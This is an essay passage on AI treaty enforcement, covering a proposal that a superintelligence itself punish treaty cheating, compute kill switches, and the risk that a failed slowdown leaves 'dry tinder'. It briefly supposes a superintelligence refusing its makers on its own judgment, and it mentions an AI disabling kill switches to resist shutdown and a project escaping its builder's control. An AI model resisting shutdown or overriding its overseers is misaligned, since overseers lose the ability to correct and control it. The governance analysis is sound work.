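Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that the superintelligence itself should enforce an AI treaty. Governments and companies would publicly declare that anyone who cheats on the treaty should lose more than they gain. The declaration would probably end up in the training data of future models, and a well-meaning superintelligence might then refuse to reward its makers for cheating. Manheim concedes that a superintelligence might obey its makers and disregard earlier promises, but thinks they would be foolish to trust such a system. But the governments most willing to cheat are likely to be the ones most confident that their AI will obey them. Manheim claims only that the declaration would shift incentives a little.

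AI Futures Project would rely on deliberate mutual vulnerability, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could hold kill switches that would destroy the chips its rival had added since the deal if the deal broke down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors.

A kill switch would be more reliable than a hacker or a missile, and it could weaken the reason to strike first. If each government kept its switch somewhere the other couldn't reach, neither would gain by pressing first, because the other could still respond. This arrangement is closer to nuclear retaliation than anything in MAIM. It would also let outsiders shut down much of a project that was escaping its builder's control. But a government that planned to cheat would try to disable the switches beforehand,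 as might an AI resisting shutdown.

The switches matter because a long slowdown would leave the world with more chips and better algorithms than it had at the start, which the research group Forethought compares to dry tinder. If the deal collapsed and the chips survived, the race that followed would be much faster than if nobody had slowed down. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a cheat could also use all the techniques the agreement had banned as too dangerous, since companies would have had to publish them. Destroying the chips would not remove that knowledge. A failed agreement could therefore be much worse than none for someone who puts the risk of extinction from an ordinary race at 10 per cent, though someone who thinks extinction is almost certain has little to lose.
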